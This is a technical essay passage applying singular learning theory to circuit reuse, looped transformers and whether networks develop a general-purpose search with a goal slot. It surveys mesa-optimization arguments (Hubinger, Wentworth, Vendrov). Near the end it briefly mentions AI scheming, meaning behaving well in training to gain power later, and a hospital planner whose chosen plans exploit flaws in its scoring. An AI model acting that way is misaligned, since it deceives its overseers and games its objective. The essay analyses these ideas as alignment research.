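Suppose that $k$ tasks need the same computation and that a circuit for it has a learning coefficient of $\lambda_g$. If the network builds a separate copy for each task and the copies don't interact, the sum rule gives a total of $k\lambda_g$. If it builds only one copy, each task also needs routing, meaning parameters that carry the task's inputs to the shared circuit and bring the result back. With a routing cost of $\lambda_r$ per task, the total is $\lambda_g + k\lambda_r$. Sharing therefore gives the lower learning coefficient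 when

$$k\lambda_r < (k-1)\lambda_g$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $k = 4$, $\lambda_g = 50$ and $\lambda_r = 5$. These values don't come from any real network. The total $\lambda$ is $4 \times 50 = 200$ for separate copies and $50 + 4 \times 5 = 70$ for the shared solution. With a million data points and equal constants, the shared solution has $10^{780}$ times the posterior weight of the separate copies. Separate copies would have more weight only if the routing term $\lambda_r$ were above 37.5 per task.

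The figure of 70 is, if anything, too high, because a change in the shared circuit can sometimes cancel a change in the routing, as when one weight doubles and the next one halves. Each such combination is an extra free direction.

With finite data, the formula slightly overstates the gap. If each task supplies a quarter of the million data points, only 250,000 points constrain each separate copy, while all million constrain the shared circuit. The free-energy term for the separate copies is then $200\log 250{,}000$, or about 2,486. With sharing, it is $50\log 1{,}000{,}000 + 20\log 250{,}000$, or about 939. The difference is 14% smaller than the simple formula gives, but the conclusion is the same.

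The formula also leaves out the weights between copies, which favor sharing. Suppose each copy has ten neurons in each of two adjacent layers, and all four copies are active on every task. The 40 neurons in the first layer have 1,600 weights to the 40 in the second. The 1,200 weights that connect different copies have to stay at zero, and each can add 1/2 to the learning coefficient, as in the linear layers discussed earlier. With one shared copy and 30 silent neurons in each layer, only 100 of the 1,600 weights matter.

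A shared circuit can serve only one task at a time. If it receives different inputs from two tasks at once, their signals mix. Transformers partly avoid this problem because they apply the same weights at every position in a text, so one circuit can handle a different call at each position.

### What the spare parameters cost

Sharing lowers $\lambda$ only if the parameters it releases become free, which can happen with ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron with a sufficiently negative bias outputs zero on all the data, so small changes to its weights have no effect and it adds nothing to $\lambda$.

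A tanh neuron is harder to switch off, because tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, is zero only when its input is zero. A tanh unit with one input, one output and no bias adds $v\tanh(wx)$ to the network's output, which is zero for every $x$ only if $v = 0$ or $w = 0$. Near the origin this gives the crossing loss $v^2w^2$, so an idle unit still adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient. That is half as much as a unit in use, which adds 1 because the data fix both its weights.

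Suppose that each copy in the example consists of 50 such units. Sharing leaves 150 of them idle, at a cost of up to 75, and the total for the shared design rises from 70 to as much as 145. That is still below 200, but more than half of the saving has gone. (Idle units can also cancel one another's contributions, so 75 is an upper limit.)

The difference between a used and an idle unit also depends on how many inputs and outputs it has. A tanh unit with 100 inputs and one output adds 50.5 to the learning coefficient when in use but only 1/2 when idle, since setting its single outgoing weight to zero silences it. If it also has 100 outputs, it adds 100 when in use and, by the product rule, 50 when idle. The argument from reuse is therefore strongest for networks whose neurons can be silenced with few constraints on their parameters, which includes ReLU networks.

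### A subroutine with many callers

The argument from modules favors circuits that pass few variables to the rest of the network. A shared subroutine tends to pass many, because it has to preserve every output that any of its callers uses. Each of these outputs adds a term to the constrained loss that Bushnaq and colleagues use for connected modules.

Suppose the circuit has 160 parameters. When only one task uses its outputs, 60 of them are free, which gives $\lambda_g = 50$. Four tasks that use different outputs might constrain all 160 parameters and raise $\lambda_g$ to 80. The total with sharing is then $80 + 20 = 100$, so sharing lowers the total by 100 instead of 130.

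The circuit's learning coefficient cannot rise any further, because each of its 160 parameters can contribute at most 1/2. More callers can only use up the remaining freedom within that circuit, whereas every extra copy adds parameters that the data must fix. Sharing can still give a higher total than separate copies if routing adds too much or if the data constrain each copy only loosely. For example, if each separate copy had a coefficient of only 20, four would total 80, which is less than the 100 for a shared circuit that has to work for every caller.

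The two arguments can therefore lead to different choices of network. Four separate copies have no links between tasks, so they score higher on a measure of modularity based on weak links. The shared design uses one circuit for all four tasks, so a change that suits one task may damage the other three, yet in this example it has half the learning coefficient. When the two pressures conflict, one has to count parameters to find which network is more degenerate, because the degree of modularity alone doesn't determine it.

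### When a routine comes too early

A standard transformer runs each of its layers once, in order, so tasks can share a circuit only if they all need it at about the same depth. A circuit in an early layer cannot use a result that a later layer produces.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) illustrates the problem with questions such as "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?" An efficient program stores one table of relationships and uses it to look up first Bob's boss and then that person's best friend. A transformer applies its layers in order, so by the time it has found the boss, it has already passed the layers that hold the table. It may need a second copy in later layers.

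For 1,000 people with ten relationships each, one table takes about 100,000 bits, two copies take 200,000, and memorizing the answer to every two-step question separately would take about a million. For a network without loops, storing two copies is therefore more efficient than memorizing every answer, though it takes twice as many bits as true reuse. In the running example, if two of the four tasks need the circuit early and two need it late, the total is $2 \times 50 + 20 = 120$, compared with 70 for full sharing and 200 for none.

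Two experiments from 2026 show this duplication, and what happens when training does not favor making a copy. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts, each linking one of 2,000 entities to another. They trained it on every fact individually and on 273,600 two-step questions, but held 2,000 of the facts out of those questions.

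The network first memorized its training questions and much later learned to perfectly answer new combinations of the facts that had not been held out. It also learned to answer questions whose first step used a held-out fact. When the second step used one, its accuracy stayed near chance however long it trained, because it had stored the fact in its lower layers, where the second step could not use it.

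Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training only the upper layers on the held-out facts, using the network's own internal representations as input. Accuracy on the failing questions improved substantially, even though the training added no two-step questions. This is good evidence that a missing copy caused much of the failure.

The ordinary facts fit the storage comparison fairly well. At about 11 bits per fact, a second copy of the 38,000 ordinary facts takes about 417,000 bits, while memorizing the answers to all the training questions takes 3 million. The network did eventually move from memorizing the answers to using a second copy of the facts. But Zhang and colleagues also used weight decay, which may favor the smaller solution independently of degeneracy, so the experiment can't show that degeneracy caused the change.

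The held-out facts are a bigger problem for the idea that degeneracy leads to general algorithms. No training question needs a second copy of them, so adding one would increase the number of effective parameters without lowering the training loss. Bayesian learning would therefore leave out this copy as well, and in a network without loops, the resulting more degenerate solution generalizes worse.

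### Loops and written steps

A looped transformer feeds its output back through the same layers. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers of their network share parameters with the bottom four, so the same four-layer block ran twice. When the second step used a held-out fact, accuracy rose to 97% if the first fact was ordinary and to 84% if it was also held out. The gains were smaller with the Llama architecture, which scored 83% and 54% in the same two cases. On questions in ordinary language, the two architectures scored between 62% and 79%.

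Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found the same contrast with different controls. A four-layer block that ran once never learned to combine two held-out facts. The same block learned to after about 7,000 passes through the data when it ran twice, and after about 2,000 when it ran four times. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as the block that runs twice, got none of these combinations right. The looped network succeeded with half as many layers of parameters, so extra depth alone does not explain the difference.

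The researchers built sharing into the architecture of these networks, so the results show what reuse makes possible, but they don't show that training would produce reuse if separate layers were also available. Neither team measured learning coefficients.

A looped block must also route intermediate results back to itself in a form that it can use as input. In the standard network of Zhang and colleagues, the representation of the intermediate entity had a cosine similarity of about zero to the form in which the early layers first handle that entity. In the looped network the similarity was 0.81. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports a looped transformer that fit all its training questions but still combined facts imperfectly, even though the intermediate answer was available before the second loop. Missing copies cannot explain that failure, and the researchers suspected the format of the answer.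 *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) likewise found, in two kinds of looped transformer, that an internal state can contain the right information in a form that the next step cannot use.

Kohli and colleagues found that looping the block more times let the network answer questions with more steps than any it had trained on, but too many loops made its predictions worse. A routine that a network calls many times in sequence, as in a search, has to stay accurate when it works on its own output.

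Looping avoids duplication but does not increase how much each parameter can store. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites controlled experiments with the looped language model Ouro in which looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits per parameter. The looped models were at least as good at combining what they had stored.

Writing out intermediate steps has a similar effect. When a language model writes down the name of Bob's boss, the name becomes part of its input and the early layers can look it up. The name is also in the right format, because it is ordinary text. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that, to answer questions with $k$ steps and $R$ types of relationship without written steps, a transformer needs either a layer of neurons as wide as the number of facts or an activation space whose dimension grows roughly as $R^k$. With written steps, one layer is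 enough for any $k$, and the dimension grows only as $R\log N + k$ for $N$ entities. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a million entities, 20 types of relationship and three steps would require 20 million neurons or 8,000 dimensions without written steps, and about 280 dimensions with them.

Ordinary training doesn't easily get around the limit within a single pass. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that the ability to answer a simple two-step question about birth years without writing anything down barely emerged in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Several hybrid architectures did not make it reliable either. The paper describes the ability as emerging late, so models with more training may well have it. Those models might copy facts or use some cleverer method. To estimate $\lambda$, one should count a subroutine once for each depth at which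 a single pass needs it, not once for each step of a long written argument.

### Sharing and short programs

A program that calls one subroutine four times is shorter than one that contains four copies of it. If degenerate networks were simply networks that implement short programs, we could argue for reuse from program length, without counting routing overhead or idle neurons.

Shorter programs are more degenerate. If a task needs only $\ell$ bits of a program that is exactly $T$ bits long, the remaining $T - \ell$ bits can be anything, so $2^{T-\ell}$ of the $2^T$ possible programs, a fraction $2^{-\ell}$, do that task in the same way. The unused bits act as free parameters, so short programs are favored without an extra rule.

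Lucius Bushnaq derived a matching result for networks in Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 post from an interpretability company. (AIT is algorithmic information theory, the study of program length.) Suppose that a Bayesian learner starts with a uniform prior over a parameter region of volume $V_{\text{all}}$. For any setting $w$ and any tolerance $\epsilon$, its total expected prediction error over $n$ data points, in bits, is at most

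$$E_n(w) + n\epsilon + \log_2\frac{V_{\text{all}}}{V_w(\epsilon)}$$

where $E_n(w)$ is the total expected error of the network with parameters $w$, and $V_w(\epsilon)$ is the volume of settings whose log-probabilities match that network's to within $\epsilon$ on every possible input. The proof keeps only the part of the prior in that volume. Every network there gives the data a probability at most $n\epsilon$ bits worse than $w$ does, and together they have a fraction $V_w(\epsilon)/V_{\text{all}}$ of the prior weight.

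The last term is the number of bits needed to specify the right region of parameter space, so it corresponds to program length. If $V_w(\epsilon)$ shrinks as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, the term is about $\lambda\log_2(1/\epsilon)$. At $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the four separate copies with $\lambda = 200$ take about 3,990 bits, and the shared design with $\lambda = 70$ takes about 1,400.

That calculation assumes the volume follows the same law as in singular learning theory, which the post leaves as an open question. The usual volume includes networks that do well on average over the training distribution, while $V_w(\epsilon)$ requires agreement on every input the learner might meet, so directions that are free only on the training data don't add to it. This stricter requirement lets the bound hold even when later data come from a different distribution.

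Urdshals and colleagues connect $\lambda$ to practical compression in a similar way. If one rounds all $d$ parameters of a network to a grid, they argue, the number of bits needed per parameter is about

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

Multiplying by $d$ gives the same total as before. The argument is informal, because it only requires a grid cell to have no more volume than the basin, not to fit inside it. With one quadratic parameter and one free one, the formula allows cells about $\epsilon^{1/4}$ wide, but rounding the quadratic parameter that coarsely can raise the loss far above $\epsilon$. In this case, a uniform grid needs twice as many bits as the formula gives. Their experiments on language models also used a loss increase of 0.5 as the tolerance. Two data points would be enough to detect a difference that large, so the close fit they found ($R^2 = 0.98$) is weak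 evidence about the fine scale at which a well-trained model's posterior operates.

Bushnaq expects that a learner using programs could do nearly as well as one using any given network, with a penalty for describing the architecture, since a program can simulate the network. The argument for reuse depends on the reverse, that a learner using a network could do nearly as well as one using programs. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. The bound applies to any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and there is no reason to think that a uniform prior over polynomials resembles a prior over programs.

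The claim might hold for architectures that can run any program, such as recurrent networks or transformers that write out their steps. Bushnaq at first thought this ability would be sufficient, but then failed to prove it for transformers. In the comments on Goodfire's post, Bushnaq traced the difficulty to unused neurons. A network can store a program with one ReLU neuron per bit and switch off the neurons that a short program doesn't need. But a neuron stays off only if its weights are small compared with its negative bias, so the network's unused parameters are constrained, unlike the unused bits of a program, which can take any value.

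Suppose that a ReLU neuron has ten inputs, which can take any combination of values between −1 and 1, and that its weights and bias lie in the same range. The neuron is silent on every input only if its bias is below minus the sum of the sizes of its incoming weights, which happens in about one in 80 million settings. An idle neuron therefore requires 26 bits, which a comparison of learning coefficients alone leaves out because the neuron adds nothing to $\lambda$. If the neuron were in use, its 11 effective parameters would require about 110 bits at a million data points. Idleness still saves a lot, but less than it would for a program, and the saving per neuron depends on the ranges chosen for the weights.

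### When a longer program is more degenerate

Even for programs, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ does not measure length once the program has continuous parameters. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) studies Turing machines, idealized computers that follow a finite table of rules. A universal machine reads the table from a tape and carries it out. Murfet and Troiani let this machine misread entries with small probabilities, and they treat these probabilities as the parameters. A program read without error is then a point in a continuous space, with its own loss and learning coefficient.

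For each possible misreading $i$ and input $x$, $g_i(x)$ is the number of ways in which a single error of that type makes the output wrong. The curvature of the loss depends on the average of $g_i(x)g_j(x)$ over inputs, which has the same form as the matrix $G$ for neural networks. If a program sorts its inputs into two kinds and handles each kind with separate rules, this average is zero for any pair of errors in rules from different branches. The average need not be zero when one of the errors is in a shared rule, because that error can damage both kinds of output.

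The count also shows how error correction affects $\lambda$. If a program gives the right answer despite any $C$ misreadings, a wrong answer takes at least $C + 1$ of them. Its probability therefore starts at order $C + 1$ in the error rates, and the loss, which behaves like the square of that probability, starts at order $2(C+1)$. For $d$ possible types of error this gives

$$\lambda \le \frac{d}{2(C+1)}$$

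Without error correction, each type can add 1/2 to the learning coefficient. If the program still works after any single error, the average contribution is at most 1/4, the same as for a parameter with a quartic loss.

The worked example is a machine that accepts a string of A's and B's if it contains an A. There are 30 ways to misread its rules. On strings of one or two letters, with two steps of running time, 24 of these errors are harmless when they occur alone. If we consider only those 24, the bound is 6 instead of 12. Some of the 24 can still be harmful in pairs. For example, the machine may mistakenly write a B over an A and then misread the rule for what to do with a B. The loss has curvature in only four of the 30 directions, which means much of the code is far less constrained than its length suggests.

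The restriction to certain errors is necessary because if the machine misreads the entry that determines its final state, no later step can correct the mistake. Murfet and Troiani therefore prove the bound only for a chosen set of errors and make no claim about $\lambda$ when every error is possible.

The case for sharing still holds when errors are corrected in the simplest way, by keeping several copies of a routine and taking a vote. If a routine has 100 types of error, each adding 1/2 to $\lambda$, a single copy has $\lambda = 50$. Three copies have 300 types of error. If the vote itself is reliable, the answer is wrong only when two copies fail together, so the loss stays below $\epsilon$ as long as the product of any two failure rates is below about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The largest volume comes from letting all three rates reach about $\epsilon^{1/4}$, which gives $\lambda = 300/4 = 75$.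 Three copies with a vote are therefore more degenerate than three copies that are all necessary, which have $\lambda = 150$, but less degenerate than a single copy with the remaining space left free.

That result would reverse if error correction added only 50 types of error and still let the routine survive any single one. The bound would then be $150/4 = 37.5$, below the 50 for the shorter program. In general, a program that corrects one error can be almost twice as long as an uncorrected one and still be more degenerate, provided that the count excludes errors it cannot correct. Murfet and Troiani conclude that Bayesian learning can prefer one algorithm over another that computes the same function, and the preferred one need not be the shortest. A low $\lambda$ in a neural network could therefore reflect a shared subroutine or a longer circuit that tolerates faults in its weights.

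## Whether maximal reuse produces a general-purpose search with a goal slot

A general-purpose search would be the most widely shared subroutine a network could have, since it could serve every task that comes down to finding a plan for some goal. If sharing lowers the learning coefficient, the most degenerate network might be one that consists mostly of a search. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) made an early version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and johnswentworth (John Wentworth's username) extended it in 2022. Its premises are:

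1. Training favors compact solutions, because they leave more parameters free.
2. Varied training tasks demand a general solution, not a list of memorized answers.
3. The most compact general solution uses a few general parts many times.
4. The most reusable part is a search that accepts any goal, because such a search can split a problem into smaller ones and call itself on each.

A search that accepts any goal has to read its goal from somewhere, so the network ends up with a goal slot.

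Most of the argument for search comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They describe a search as a compressed version of the policy it produces, because the network has to encode only how to find good actions, not the actions themselves. Their example is a program that must output the path through one long maze. A procedure for solving any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in this one, so a strong enough preference for short programs could produce a general maze solver even if training contains only one maze. But this solver doesn't need a goal slot, since the exit could be a fixed part of it. The argument for the slot comes from Wentworth's point about search calling itself.

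Hubinger and colleagues also give a toy model of why variety favors search. An environment has $N$ instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training provides $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Building a search that contributes $x$ bits of its own each time it runs uses up $f(x)$ of them, and the remainder goes into tuning the policy, spread evenly over the instances. Each instance then receives

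$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. To put numbers on this, let $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With 20 instances the best choice is $x = 10$, which gives each instance 505 bits, hardly more than the 500 it would get from tuning alone. With 200 instances the best choice puts everything into the search, and each instance gets 100 bits instead of 50.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs its own policy. If the 200 instances fell into four groups that could each share a policy, $N$ would effectively be 4, and tuning alone would give each instance 2,500 bits. The model compares search only with separate policies and leaves out heuristics that serve many instances.

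### How one search can serve many goals

Wentworth calls a search retargetable if a different goal produces a different plan without any change to the search. A retargetable path-finder that can plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can also plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which may be the first leg of the longer trip. It can therefore solve a large problem by calling itself on smaller ones, with a new goal each time. A planner with Seattle built in could not do this. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that a retargetable search is useful even to a network with only one training goal, if the network solves problems by splitting them up.

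No search is efficient without heuristics, which are rules of thumb for what to try first. If every goal needed its own heuristics, a general-purpose search would no longer be compact. Wentworth argues that it can stay compact because there are general methods for generating heuristics, and because many heuristics depend on the environment but not on the goal.

The best-understood method for generating search heuristics is problem relaxation, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints and using the solution to the easier version as a guide to the full problem. If we ignore a maze's walls, for example, the shortest way to the exit is a straight line. A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, can use the length of this line as its estimate of the remaining distance. It adds the estimate to the length of the route so far and extends the route with the smallest total. If one junction is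 6 steps from the start and 5 from the exit in a straight line, and another is 4 from the start and 9 from the exit, the totals are 11 and 13, so A* continues from the first. The rule needs no parameters for any particular exit, because the exit's position is an input.

Some heuristics depend only on the environment. For example, a person with little free time does well to find a free hour first, whether planning a grocery trip, a workout or a meeting. Wentworth attributes this to all goals in one environment facing the same constraints, such as physical law, money and time, of which the same few tend to be tight. Stored solutions to common subproblems can also speed up the search for many different goals.

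Such heuristics need few parameters but can require a lot of computation. In a maze with long walls, the exit may be 5 steps away in a straight line but 50 steps away by the shortest path, and A* may explore much of the maze before reaching it. A table of the true distances would remove the need to explore, but a maze with 1,000 junctions would need 1,000 numbers for each exit. So whether a search beats a set of tables depends on whether parameters or computation is scarcer.

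### Compactness when computation is limited

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) argues that computation is the binding limit in deep learning. With unlimited computing time, the shortest program for a task is usually some kind of brute-force search. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but a list of ten items has about 3.6 million possible orders. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, so any computation it uses for search is unavailable for running a better set of heuristics.

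This objection affects which solutions are available, but not their learning coefficients, since using less computation does not in itself lower $\lambda$. A search that needs more serial steps than the network has layers is not a low-loss solution, however few parameters it would need. Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where heuristics offer no shortcut and search needs little extra computation.

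Hubinger and colleagues had similarly expected a penalty on description length to favor search and a penalty on running time to count against it. They and Vendrov also note that evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain's wiring only indirectly, so the wiring is under pressure to be compressible, whereas deep learning sets each weight directly. Humans' ability to search for plans is therefore weaker evidence about neural networks than it first appears.

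In the comments on Wentworth's post, Vendrov raised a separate objection to the first premise. Vendrov argued that, on the standard explanation, large networks generalize because weight decay leads to small weights, not because training favors short descriptions. Pressure toward small weights can conflict with pressure toward short descriptions. For example, one solution might need 100 weights of exactly 0.1 and another four weights of exactly 1. The squared weights sum to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so weight decay favors the first. Their effective parameter counts are 100 and 4, so Bayesian learning with equal prior weights favors the second.

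Lucius Bushnaq replied with some mathematics hinting that the two pressures may be nearly equivalent. A penalty on weights discourages passing information between parts of the network, which should leave it with fewer independent features and a broader basin. Bushnaq also recalled that connection costs had seemed to broaden basins in the group's experiments. It is therefore plausible that weight decay and degeneracy often favor the same networks, but the example above shows that they don't always.

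Part of the disagreement is over what counts as search. Vendrov means a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best one, while Wentworth means any procedure that solves a broad class of problems. Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations without evaluating candidates, fits Wentworth's definition but not Vendrov's.

A small linear example shows why this matters for the goal slot. Suppose ten control settings $a$ produce ten measured quantities $Ma$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix. If a goal $g$ is a list of ten target values, the right settings are $M^{-1}g$. A network could store a table of ten settings for each of $K$ goals, which takes $10K$ effective parameters (ignoring those needed to recognize each goal). Or it could store one $10 \times 10$ matrix that computes the settings from the goal. For up to ten linearly independent goals, both designs use the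 same number of effective parameters, because $K$ goals put only $10K$ constraints on the matrix. Beyond ten goals, the matrix stays at 100 parameters while the table keeps growing. The matrix design has a perfect goal slot, yet it never compares two plans. A network could therefore have the goal slot that Wentworth's alignment proposal requires without doing anything Vendrov would call search.

Wentworth's reply moved Vendrov substantially toward expecting algorithms like A*, mainly because general methods for generating heuristics exist. Vendrov still rejected the argument from compactness, and accepted the argument from recursion only for recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly. A standard transformer would need a separate copy of the search for each depth at which a single forward pass calls it. *Searching for Search* makes the same point about the function that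 evaluates a search's options. The argument relies on recursion to get from search to a goal slot, so this is a serious gap when the argument is applied to a single forward pass, though less so for models that write out their reasoning.

### Novel problems and a question about the posterior

Thane Ruthenis pointed out in the same comments that the argument for generality doesn't have to rely on compactness. Agents in the real world often face new problems whose answers they cannot have memorized. If failure is fatal, this selects directly for the ability to solve new problems. Ruthenis added that something similar happens in machine learning, because training often does not repeat examples. Wentworth agreed that the post had missed this.

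In singular learning theory, the pressure from novel problems acts through the loss. A lookup table fails on examples it doesn't contain, so its expected loss is high and the size of its basin hardly matters. Novelty is therefore a stronger argument against memorization than compactness is. It is a weaker argument for search, because if the new problems are new combinations of familiar parts, anything that can recombine those parts will do well, including a collection of heuristics. A Bayesian learner also responds only to the novelty in its training data, not to problems it meets later.

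Daniel Murfet asked whether there is a general principle of Bayesian statistics, not specific to neural networks, by which general-purpose search algorithms tend to dominate the posterior. He had in mind inference on sequences of various lengths, where a model predicts better if it learns from the earlier part of a sequence. The later result of Murfet and Troiani on algorithms that compute the same function suggests that the question is well posed, but it doesn't show whether the posterior favors search. An answer would require the learning coefficients of a search algorithm and its best competing algorithm on the same data, and nobody has calculated these for any realistic task.

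### Three designs for many goals

The argument from compactness usually compares search with a large set of specialized circuits. A better comparison would be with a design that shares parts without containing a search. We can compare how many effective parameters a network needs to pursue $K$ different goals under three designs. The numbers are illustrative.

- **Design A** has a separate circuit for each goal, at 100 per goal. The total is $100K$.
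- **Design B** has a shared library of useful subroutines, which costs 300, and a small task head for each goal that selects and combines them, at 20 per goal. The total is $300 + 20K$.
- **Design C** has a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and a search that uses it. Together these cost 800. Each goal needs only a short code to put in the slot, at 5 per goal. The total is $800 + 5K$.

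| Goals (K) | A: separate circuits | B: library and heads | C: search and goal codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 320 | 805 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 850 |
| 34 | 3,400 | 980 | 970 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,300 | 1,300 |

Design A needs the fewest effective parameters for up to three goals, B for four to 33, and C for 34 or more. At ten goals, C needs 350 more effective parameters than B, so its $\lambda$ is higher by 175. With a million data points and equal constants, B then has $10^{1050}$ times the posterior weight of C. At 100 goals, C has $10^{3000}$ times the posterior weight of B.

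Reuse counts heavily against A at ten goals and at 100, but it leaves the choice between B and C open. Wentworth's premise that training favors a few general pieces over many specialized ones is true of B as well, since B uses its library for every goal. To get from reuse to search, one needs a further premise about costs. If $F_B$ and $F_C$ are the fixed costs, $h$ is the cost of a task head and $g$ the cost of a goal code (with $h$ greater than $g$), then C is cheaper when

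$$K > \frac{F_C - F_B}{h - g}$$

which is $500/15$, or about 33, for the numbers above. If a task head cost 10 instead of 20, the crossover would move to 100 goals, and if it cost 5 or less, C would never catch up. Depth matters too. If the search accounts for 300 of the 800 and a single pass has to call it at three depths, two extra copies raise the fixed cost to 1,400 and the crossover to about 73 goals.

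The fixed terms may also grow with the number of goals. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge (2023) argues that a system whose goal, planner and world model are fully separable has to learn information irrelevant to its current goal, in case another goal needs it, and give up shortcuts that work for only one goal. If each additional goal adds 10 to the world model, C's total is $800 + 15K$, which drops below B's only after 100 goals. If each adds 15, it never does. The library in B could grow as well. If only the library grew, by 10 per goal, the crossover would come at 20 goals.

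Ruthenis describes something close to B in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. In one example, a prompt defines the made-up word "vulpnftj" as −1 and asks for the sum of 3 and vulpnftj. Ruthenis suggests that a language model can answer 2 because it has an arithmetic module with blanks for the names and values of variables. More abstract modules have blanks for the type of equation or the branch of mathematics, and a prompt fills in the blanks at every level. Ruthenis contrasts this with general intelligence, which takes an objective as an input at every step and can build new modules when the old ones don't fit.

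The parameter counts suggest no sharp line between having general intelligence and lacking it, though Ruthenis thinks there is one. As the blanks in B become more general, each task head needs less machinery of its own, until it is little more than a code that specifies a goal. A very general library with very small heads would be hard to distinguish from a search with a goal slot.

All these comparisons assume equal loss. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that the theory sometimes favors a simpler model over a more accurate one.

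### When there is only one goal

With a single training goal, C costs 805 and A costs 100. As the maze example shows, a search may still be worthwhile if the alternative is a very long list of actions. The slot is another matter. Suppose that a goal code $g$ of five numbers feeds 50 neurons in the search through a matrix of weights $R$, and that these neurons have biases $b$. If the goal never changes, the neurons always receive the same contribution,

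$$Rg + b$$

and the data can constrain only these 50 sums. There are 305 parameters in $R$, $g$ and $b$, so 255 directions are free. Along one of them, $g$ shrinks to zero while the biases take over its contribution, and no output changes at any point. The network with a goal code and the network with a built-in goal lie in the same flat region, so degeneracy gives no reason to expect one over the other. Even where the code isn't zero, no training example tests what the search would do with a different one. Writing a new goal into it might produce nonsense.

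If a network is trained on $K$ goals that each need their own setting of the 50 sums, storing the settings separately means fixing $50K$ parameters. If the network instead gives each goal a five-number code, it has $5K$ numbers in the codes, plus 250 weights and 50 biases to convert codes into settings. Of these, 30 are free, because the weights and biases can undo any invertible mixing of the code (25 parameters) and any shift of it (5). That leaves $270 + 5K$ parameters to fix for six or more goals. The two designs fix the same number at six goals, but at 100 goals separate storage fixes 5,000 and the code fixes 770. A code this short works only if the goals differ in just five ways that matter to the search. Goals that vary in 40 independent ways would need 40 numbers each.

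A search that calls itself on subproblems has to handle many goals even if training has only one final goal, because each call needs its own subgoal. Recursion could therefore produce a working slot for subgoals, but the final goal could still be built into whatever part of the network starts the first call. Someone who wanted to change the final goal would then have to find that part.

### When the input supplies the goal

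Language models usually receive their goals as text, so a network that can read the request doesn't need separate parameters for each goal. Suppose reading requests takes 200 parameters in both B and C. Design C then needs 1,000 parameters in total, however many goals there are. Design B can also take details from the request, as in Ruthenis's example, so it needs only one task head for each kind of task. With $J$ kinds of task it needs $500 + 20J$ parameters, the same as C when $J = 25$. For 5,000 goals of 20 kinds, B needs 900 parameters, which is still fewer than C.

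So a large variety of requests does not favor search unless many kinds of task remain after the library has absorbed what they have in common. If C does win, its slot is most likely to work as Wentworth hopes in this setting, because training tests the search with many different slot contents. But the slot holds the current request, so being able to change it wouldn't show that the network also stores a lasting goal of its own there.

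### A narrow but strong interface

A goal slot looks like a good interface by the standards of the argument from modules, because it passes few variables to the rest of the network. But a small change to the goal can alter every plan. Whether a goal slot is efficient despite this sensitivity depends on what the network would use instead.

If the loss scale is 0.000001 and each of five slot variables affects the output with strength 1, each variable can move over a thousandth of its range, which leaves a fraction $10^{-15}$ of the volume. In a messier network, information about the goal might travel through 500 independent variables with links of strength 0.01. Each of those can move over a tenth of its range, so together they leave a fraction $10^{-500}$. The slot leaves far more volume than this network, but less than a design that needed fewer than 15 of the weak links.

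The slot is also only one of the interfaces in design C. The search has to query the world model about many variables, and which ones depends on the goal. The world model may therefore have very little freedom left, however narrow the slot is, like the subroutine with many callers in the previous section.

### The dispute over goal slots

Carlsmith treats clean and messy goal-directedness as the ends of a spectrum and places humans somewhere in the middle. People can take on arbitrary new tasks, which suggests some kind of reusable engine for reasoning about means and ends. But much of what they do comes from habits and local impulses. A bond trader with good instincts often beats one who reasons explicitly about every trade, even though the same instincts would fail in another market. Carlsmith expects that pressure to adapt to many environments favors explicit reasoning, while pressure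 to be fast in a narrow range of environments favors heuristics. The same two pressures separate B from C.

Belrose and Pope (2024) are more skeptical of goal slots. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they dispute the claim that trained AIs will probably scheme, meaning that they behave well in training to gain power later. One argument for that claim is that many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behavior. Belrose and Pope think this kind of counting makes sense, if at all, only when an AI's goal is a separate component that explains the rest of its behavior, so they argue against the idea that AIs have such a component.

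Belrose and Pope mainly argue that goal slots are inefficient. Engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules, and Belrose and Pope quote Millidge on the drawbacks of full flexibility. But a network trained as a whole may still develop distinct parts, just as organisms have distinct organs even though evolution selected them for their overall performance.

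Millidge's essay also gives less support than the quotation suggests. It describes full separation as one end of a trade-off, says that specialization takes few resources for one or a few tasks, and leaves open where a more general system would fall. The quotation omits the sentence saying that the answer depends on the shape of the trade-off. In the three-design comparison, Millidge's point is clearly right at $K = 1$ and uncertain at $K = 100$.

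Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit inner objective may have little to do with what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner that gets $N$ plans from a language model, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest risk score. Its behavior depends on which plans the language model generates as well as on the scoring. If $N$ is very large, the chosen plan may exploit flaws in the scoring, for example by having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

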